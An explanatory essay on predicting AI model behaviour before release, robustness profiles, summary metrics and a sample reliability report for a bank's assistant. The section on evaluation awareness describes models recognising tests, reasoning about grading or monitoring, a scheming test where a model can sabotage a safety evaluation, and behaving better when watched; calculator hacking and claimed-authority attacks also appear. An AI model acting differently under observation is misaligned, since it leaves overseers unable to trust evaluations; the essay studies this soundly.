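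OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error of a forecast $f$ of a rate $r$ as $\max(f/r,\; r/f)$, so that guessing twice the true rate and guessing half of it count equally. The median error across releases was 1.5. Most behaviours change little from one release to the next, so a low median error is fairly easy to achieve. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates also gives a median error of about 1.5. The simulation was wrong by more than a factor of two for five of the 20 behaviours, and the old rates were for seven, but the worst error from the old rates was only about fivefold.

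The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because rates vary widely between behaviours, from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

For their registered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the outcome. If $K$ of $N$ real replies showed the behaviour, the score is

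$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ for the hypothesis that it would be better). This score gives common behaviours much more weight. Forecasting fabricated facts too low by a factor of 2.5 costs about 40 times as much as forecasting extremism too low by a factor of 3.5. Leaving out calculator hacking would still put the old rates ahead on average, while leaving out fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead.

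OpenAI puts more emphasis on the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for eight of these 11 behaviours, but for only three of the other nine. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the behaviours by outcome. The 11 are all behaviours for which "no change" turned out to be a poor forecast, and before release nobody knows which behaviours those will be.

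For eight behaviours, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of these rates then moved in the forecast direction. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose when the forecast had predicted a fall.

For six of nine kinds of content, the simulation also beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't present the result as confirmation. The original forecasts from 6 March did not significantly beat either alternative.

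### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations, or because the test set-up differs from the real product. To separate these errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations after release. The ratio of the actual rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{test set-up}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}}_{\text{changed conversations}}.$$

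The model is the same in both factors; only the set-up differs in the left one, and only the openings differ in the right. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, as would happen if the set-up halved the measured rate and the old conversations doubled it.

The largest errors came mainly from the test set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the set-up must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's. They have since removed this difference, so if they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better.

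The bank can check its set-up before release by having its current assistant reply again to the openings of its own logged conversations. If the assistant leaks in 1% of real conversations but only 0.5% of replayed ones, something in the set-up is wrong. Doubling the new model's forecast to compensate would be risky, because the fault may affect the two models differently. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, such a correction would have improved OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 about as often as it worsened them.

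Changes in conversations over time still matter. In the earlier releases, the typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating system prompts in those weeks, so users may not have caused the variation. The researchers suggest drawing openings from the most recent conversations. For GPT-5.4, they used openings from a period that ended in January and measured the outcomes in March.

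A realistic test is harder to build when the model uses tools. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

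To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell the difference would choose it 50% of the time. The experiment used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

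### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is in a test. If the model then behaves differently, being tested is itself a change of condition, and it accompanies every intervention the tester makes. Let $a$ be the share of conversations that the model takes for tests, $r_T$ its failure rate in those conversations and $r_U$ its rate in the others. Its overall failure rate is

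$$r = a\,r_T + (1-a)\,r_U.$$

Suppose the bank's assistant leaks in 1% of the conversations it thinks are tests and in 10% of the others. If it recognises 99% of the bank's tests, the bank will measure a leak rate of about 1.1%. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, the leak rate with customers will be about 9.6%. Rewording the requests or adding typing errors won't expose the problem if the altered requests still look like tests. The assistant may then appear to have a wide range of invariance, but that range won't include ordinary use.

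Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how people might grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
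| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The clues in ordinary tests were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real users also gave the model informal tests or school assignments, which explains many of the false alarms in real traffic.

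These figures strongly support using replayed conversations, but they don't show how much awareness changes behaviour, because classifying a conversation when asked is different from noticing a test unprompted and acting on it. The 26.8% is also an average over 15 tests of scheming. More than half the samples came from one test, in which a model can sabotage a safety evaluation, and the rate there was 43.7%. No other test in the group exceeded about 14%. The comparison also leaves out the "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations too, so awareness may not explain why those prompts gave poorer forecasts.

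Newer models may recognise replayed tasks as tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced awareness of a test.

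That exclusion helps, but it can't remove awareness that a model doesn't express. The original conversations came from several models, so the 0.76% isn't Astra's rate in real use. For this reason OpenAI puts more trust in the realism test, in which the judge mistook Astra's replayed ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses.

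Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-6 Astra said it was aware of being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of its responses in Apollo's own scenarios, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

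### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates differed from the rates seen after release by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

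A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. Its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show that a bank's assistant stays within three percentage points. The old conversations did reveal a new fault in GPT-5.1, calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use.

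Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for the eight kinds of misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. They also report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most relevant to agents than for the others. All six are among those eight kinds of misalignment, so Sheahan and Carroll must have calculated the 37 differently from the average of 3.6. In any case, WildChat is a poor source of data for forecasting how agents behave, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

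Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ranking these 11 by flags and by Petri score gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. This may mean that everyday failures predict serious ones. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failures, in which case the agreement is weak evidence of how models behave when the stakes are high.

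### Behaviour that a replay can't reach

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the measured rate for the oversampling.

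The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded that no new kind had a rate of 0.003% or more. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies. The researchers checked in retrospect that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

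The results also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The ChatGPT study left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive requests. If the bank rents its model from OpenAI, its callers' conversations are among those excluded, so it can't assume that the published errors apply to its assistant.

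Each forecast covers a single reply, so if the bank's new assistant asks callers an extra question, the replay ends before anyone answers it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early experiments with chat, but it may help with longer tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that staff using a long-running model saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

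Old conversations also contain little evidence about new uses. If the new assistant can make payments and the old one couldn't, the bank's log has no conversations in which a caller tricked the assistant into making a payment, so the bank would have to write those scenarios itself.

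## How can invariance be reported without one misleading score?

Suppose the bank is choosing between two new assistants. Both leak in 5% of ordinary conversations. The testers apply four families of changes at three strengths each, and both assistants leak in an average of 6% of conversations across these 12 conditions. The table shows their *robustness profiles*, which are results broken down by family and strength of change. The failure rates are invented.

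| Family | A, mild | A, medium | A, strong | B, mild | B, medium | B, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 5% | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Typing errors | 5% | 6% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 26% |
| Irrelevant text | 5% | 6% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Claimed authority | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 12% |

Assistant A gets slightly worse as the changes get stronger. Assistant B leaks less than usual after rewordings and irrelevant text but more when a caller claims authority. These shifts partly cancel out in its average, as Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain did in Gringras's scaffold. B also copes well with typing errors up to medium strength but leaks in a quarter of conversations when they are stronger. A manager who saw only the two averages would think the assistants were interchangeable.

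The average also leaves out anything nobody tested. Suppose A leaks in 20% of Polish conversations at every strength and B in 2%. Adding Polish to the table would raise A's average to 8.8% and lower B's to 5.2%. A table can include a row marked "not tested", whereas an average gives the missing family a weight of zero without showing that it is missing.

Real agents that score the same under normal conditions can lose very different amounts when conditions change. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four things an agent receives: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. They removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors, giving 12 families of alterations. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64% on unaltered office tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark. Across the 12 families, Hunyuan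 fell to 54.1% and Qwen to 36.4%. The equal starting scores come from only 25 tasks, so the models' true abilities may well differ, but the gap between the two losses is large.

The pattern of harm also differed between the two benchmarks. Among the five models with results for every family of changes on both, several families did similar harm on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. An agent can pass that test only by asking for the missing information, so it's a directional test, meaning that behaviour should change. Averaging it with the others combines failures to respond to a change that matters with responses to changes that don't.

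### What each summary keeps

The next table applies six common summaries to the two invented assistants. The 90th percentile is the lowest rate that at least 90% of the conditions don't exceed.

| Summary | A | B | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6% | 6% | Which conditions fail |
| Median | 6% | 2% | How bad the worse half is |
| 90th percentile | 7% | 12% | The very worst conditions |
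| Best-to-worst spread | 3 points | 24 points | Whether the rates are high or low |
| Highest family average | 6.3% | 10% | The strength at which failures begin |
| Worst condition | 8% | 26% | Everything else |

B looks three times better than A by the median but three times worse by the worst condition. B's family averages are also misleading, because typing errors and claims of authority both average 10% even though one family is safe up to a point and then suddenly causes problems, while the other causes problems throughout.

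A median and a mean together can reveal a few extreme cases. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens that Hunyuan used in successful runs. Their changes raised the mean by 73% but left the median almost the same, because a few runs used far more tokens. Percentiles can also reveal extreme cases, but a percentile over a list of conditions, like the share of tests passed, depends on how many conditions of each kind are on the list. If the testers ran 30 rewordings instead of three, all with a 2% failure rate, B's 90th percentile would fall from 12% to 8%.

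The best-to-worst spread is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of conditions. Suppose an assistant leaks in 6% of conversations under all 12 conditions, and the testers run 200 conversations under each. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 5.5 points between the best and worst measured rates, which is more than A's true spread.

A spread in scores may also have several causes. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models protect other people's personal information, reports the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range over differently worded questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was 37.5 points with one judge and 43.3 with another. Some questions were easy or hard in any wording, so wording doesn't explain the whole range. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes how to separate the effects of wording and question when every model has answered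 every question in 100 versions of the prompt. Averaging over questions first shows how much a model's score varies between prompts, and averaging over prompts first shows how much it varies between questions.

Reporting the worst family reveals a weak spot that a single score could hide. But using the same results to choose that family and estimate its rate is a form of circular analysis, and tends to exaggerate the rate. The tester can allow for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of conditions. With eight conditions, each interval's chance of missing the true rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

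### A curve and the area under it

A *degradation curve* plots performance against the strength of a change, so it would show B's sudden rise. Researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it, to compare many curves at once. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, did this in a study of *diffusion language models*, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy on clean text and $A_r$ its accuracy when a share $r$ of the characters or words is corrupted, the relative loss and the area are

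$$\mathrm{RDI}(r) = \frac{A_0 - A_r}{A_0}, \qquad \mathrm{AURDI} \approx \sum_r \mathrm{RDI}(r)\,\Delta r .$$

Yadav and colleagues compared two diffusion models with ordinary models of similar size, using nine kinds of noise at three or four rates each, for a total of 32 conditions. LLaDA-8B lost a smaller share of its accuracy than LLaMA-3-8B in about nine conditions out of ten. Dream-7B showed no such advantage over Qwen2.5-7B, and it did significantly worse on mathematics problems. They conclude that robustness to noise depends on how a particular model was trained and does not follow from the diffusion method.

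The table gives some of the areas for the first pair on mathematics problems. Lower is better.

| Noise | LLaDA-8B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 0.580 | 0.749 |
| Swapped neighbouring characters | 0.525 | 0.701 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 0.129 | 0.389 |
| Deleted words | 0.560 | 0.766 |
| Synonyms | 0.242 | 0.280 |

These values can't be areas as the formula defines them, because a loss of at most 1 over noise rates up to 0.30 gives an area of at most 0.30. They are probably areas divided by the width of the noise range, which would make each one an average loss. The paper also calls look-alike letters the most damaging character-level noise for diffusion models, but LLaDA's areas for them are the smallest of the five character-level types on both benchmarks with published areas. Readers need to check the curves to resolve this contradiction.

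Even when calculated correctly, the area under a curve of accuracy loss can be the same for a gradual decline and a sudden one. Suppose one model loses 10%, 20% and 30% of its accuracy when 10%, 20% and 30% of words are misspelled. Another loses nothing at the two lower rates and 90% at the highest. If straight lines join the points, both areas are 0.045. A bank whose customers rarely misspell more than a fifth of their words should prefer the second model, while one that expects worse typing should avoid it.

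Dividing by clean accuracy also hides how accurate each model is. On general-knowledge questions, LLaDA lost an average of 32% of its clean accuracy and LLaMA lost 41%, so LLaDA was more robust by this measure. But LLaMA answered a larger share of the noisy questions correctly (32%) than LLaDA did of the clean ones (18.5%).

Another way to shorten a curve is to report where it breaks. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests, in seven families with five levels each. The *collapse point* of a family is the lowest level $k$ at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline:

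$$\mathrm{CP} = \min\{k : \mathrm{acc}(L_k) < 0.8\,\mathrm{acc}(L_0)\}.$$

All four models collapsed at some level of change when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of it. GPT-4o-mini also collapsed in families of changes that added context, but Gemini 2.5 Flash handled those families well. For six of the families, Golsefid assigned levels by measuring the finished text, because a generator prompted for a strong change may produce a mild one.

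The collapse point helps testers decide where to look, but 80% is too lenient for many purposes. A model could fall from 95% to 77% without reaching the collapse point, even though its failures had risen from 5% to 23%. In the seventh family, questions with no answer, the five levels are different kinds of question, such as missing information or an impossible premise. A collapse at "level five" means only that the model failed on impossible premises, not that it failed under a stronger change.

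Golsefid's single summary score, stability, weights each test by the number of characters changed. A page of harmless padding therefore counts much more than a short instruction to ignore the rules, but the bank needs the opposite.

### Twelve measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to replace a single accuracy score with a profile. It takes four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve measures that run from 0 to 1.

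| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, changes of data format, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent solves, and a score that combines both |
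| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and how mild the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, they ran each task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, the task scores $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so readers need its accuracy too.

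Each robustness measure is a ratio with a ceiling:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\; 1\right).$$

The ratio makes strong and weak agents comparable, but it isn't suited to rare failures. If the bank's leak rate rises from 1% to 4%, the share of safe conversations falls from 99% to 96%, and the ratio is still 0.97. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides improvements, which may be a sign that a rewording made the task easier. The cap slightly lowers the score even for an agent that the change doesn't affect, because chance can move the ratio below 1 but not above it.

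Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Removing those tasks improved nearly every agent's predictability and safety scores.

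Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Outcomes remained inconsistent even for the newest models. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Stated confidence came to match success rates more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at predicting which particular tasks the models would fail.

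Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, and differed far more in how they handled rewordings. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased request. The fault test was mild, though. According to the published code, the software triggers a fault in 20% of calls, then retries up to three times with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

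$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of meeting any fault at all.

Some rewordings may have made the questions easier. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording mentions both France and Paris, so the model no longer has to work them out.

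### Leaving safety out of the overall score

To compare agents, the researchers also calculated an overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still get a high average. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit that good scores on the other measures can't offset.

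This is the right decision, but their safety score is itself an average. It equals

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}),$$

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits four of the lowest. The bank would need to see how many violations there were at each severity, which the researchers do report for τ-bench.

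Their argument also applies to robustness. Each of the three robustness ratios counts for one ninth of the overall score, so if an agent loses 45% of its accuracy when users rephrase their requests, its overall score falls by only 0.05. This would be a serious fault in a customer-service agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other weights may suit other uses, and advise readers to look at the individual measures instead of relying on the total.

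The total also affects their main finding. Two of the three robustness ratios were already near their maximum, so they could raise the total only slightly, however much the models improved. An agent that starts to solve tasks it always used to fail may even become less consistent. The overall reliability score did rise slowly, but the separate results for consistency and rewording are better evidence that agents remain unreliable.

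### When the metric changes the order

A profile can still mislead if it uses only one metric. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages in six ways and measured two effects on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Output divergence* is the share of the model's continuation that changes. *Negative log-likelihood* measures how badly the model predicts a text's tokens.

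| Change | Divergence, 30% altered | Neg. log-likelihood, 5% altered | Neg. log-likelihood, 30% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard slips | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

With 30% of the text altered, random tokens do the most damage by log-likelihood, but random characters do the most by the other metric. With 5% altered, random characters are worst by both. The disagreement at 30% may arise partly because random tokens are hard to predict by design, so log-likelihood partly measures how strange the text has become. The models are too old for the numbers to matter now, but the problem doesn't depend on their age.

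Reporting losses in points or percentages can also change which benchmark appears to be hit harder, even though both descriptions are correct. In Xu and colleagues' study, the average score fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon. Because Toolathlon scores were low to begin with, the relative loss was larger there, at 26.4% compared with 21.8% on APEX-Agents, and the researchers conclude that Toolathlon was hit harder.

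### The case for a single score

People who prefer one number have good reasons. The bank has to decide whether to release its assistant, and a table of 12 rates doesn't settle that. Rabanser and colleagues themselves suggest that organisations set minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use. Comparing models also requires a summary, because their study of 15 models on 12 measures and two benchmarks produced 360 scores, too many to rank the models by reading each one.

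A single score can be less misleading than a long profile, because a seller can pick the most favourable results from a profile. The maker of assistant B could truthfully advertise that it leaks less than usual in eight of 12 conditions. Chance can also produce favourable results for the seller to pick. In a profile of 35 cells with independent 95% intervals, there is an 83% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate.

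These arguments support choosing one measure before the test, but they don't justify publishing only that measure. The bank can name a *primary measure* and a pass mark in advance, base its decision on them, and publish the whole profile beside the result. The maker of B then can't pick a row that favours B after seeing the results, and a customer who writes in Polish can still find the rate for Polish. If the bank later changes its primary measure, it should report old and new results under both measures, so that readers can tell whether a higher score is due to a better assistant or to the change of measure.

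Whether a model meets a limit can depend on the measure used. The bank's assistant meets the 4% limit on its weighted failure rate but exceeds it in its worst condition. The weighted rate is suitable if the bank wants to limit the total number of leaks, and the worst-condition rate is suitable if it wants to protect every kind of customer.

Judging an assistant by its worst condition can mean rejecting a good one. Suppose the assistant's true leak rate is 2% under all eight conditions, and the bank requires every 95% interval to lie below 4%. With 500 conversations per condition, the assistant passes each condition about 70% of the time but passes all eight only about 6% of the time. With 2,000 conversations per condition, it passes all eight more than 99% of the time. If the bank adds conditions without running more conversations in each, it will reject good assistants, and its developers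 will soon learn to propose fewer conditions.

Developers can still train towards a fixed measure. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can optimise reliability scores without removing the underlying faults. The profile gives some protection because it shows when an improvement appears only in the condition that sets the score.

### A report for the bank

Developers rarely publish even part of such a profile. Rabanser's group says in Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft guidance from the US standards institute, that current benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call average task success the least informative form of evidence. They argue that anyone claiming reliability must define failure, state the operating conditions and document the evidence, which can expire when the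 system changes.

The bank's report could begin with the results for every condition. The rates for whole families match the earlier tables, but typing errors and long text now each appear at two strengths.

| Condition | Share of use | Leaks | Rate | 95% interval | Below 4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 50% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | yes |
| Reworded | 30% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | yes |
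| Typing errors in 8% of words | 6% | 6 of 500 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | yes |
| Typing errors in 18% of words | 6% | 14 of 500 | 2.8% | 1.7% to 4.6% | undecided |
| 500 words of irrelevant text | 2.5% | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | yes |
| 5,000 words of irrelevant text | 2.5% | 30 of 500 | 6% | 4.2% to 8.4% | no |
| Polish | 2.5% | 60 of 1,000 | 6% | 4.7% to 7.6% | no |
| Claimed authority | 0.5% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 17.6% to 22.6% | no |

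Taken together, the long-text tests have a failure rate of 4%, exactly at the limit. Splitting them by length shows that the assistant handles 500 words but fails with 5,000. For heavier typing errors, the bank needs more conversations before it can tell whether the assistant passes or fails.

The rest of the report states what the numbers mean and where they stop.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant version 3, with the system prompt, scaffold and sampling settings in use on 1 November |
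| Behaviour | States an account balance before verifying the caller |
| Tolerance | Three points above a baseline of 1%, so a limit of 4%, fixed before testing |
| Primary measure | Passes only if the 95% interval for every condition lies below 4% |
| Result | Does not pass: three conditions above the limit, one undecided |
| Sample | 6,000 conversations, each with a different request and run once |
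| Judge | One model version with fixed instructions; staff checked 50 replies per condition without knowing the condition, and agreed with 399 of 400 verdicts |
| Weights | Shares of use from 1,000 conversations logged in October |
| Weighted failure rate | 1.49%, interval 1.1% to 1.9%, not counting uncertainty about the shares |
| Worst family | Claimed authority, 20%; interval 16.8% to 23.7% after allowing for the choice among eight conditions |
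| Check for too little change | 970 of 1,000 further callers who had passed the identity check received their balance |
| Not tested | Combinations of changes; typing errors in more than 18% of words; more than 5,000 words of text; other languages; repeated attempts by one caller |
| Expiry | Any change to the model, system prompt, scaffold or settings |

The bank could keep the assistant but pass any conversation that is in Polish or includes a claim of authority to staff, and cut off irrelevant text after 500 words. Each step changes the scaffold, so the bank would have to rerun the tests under its own expiry rule. It would also have to measure how often the new software misses a claim of authority, because the assistant would still handle those conversations itself.
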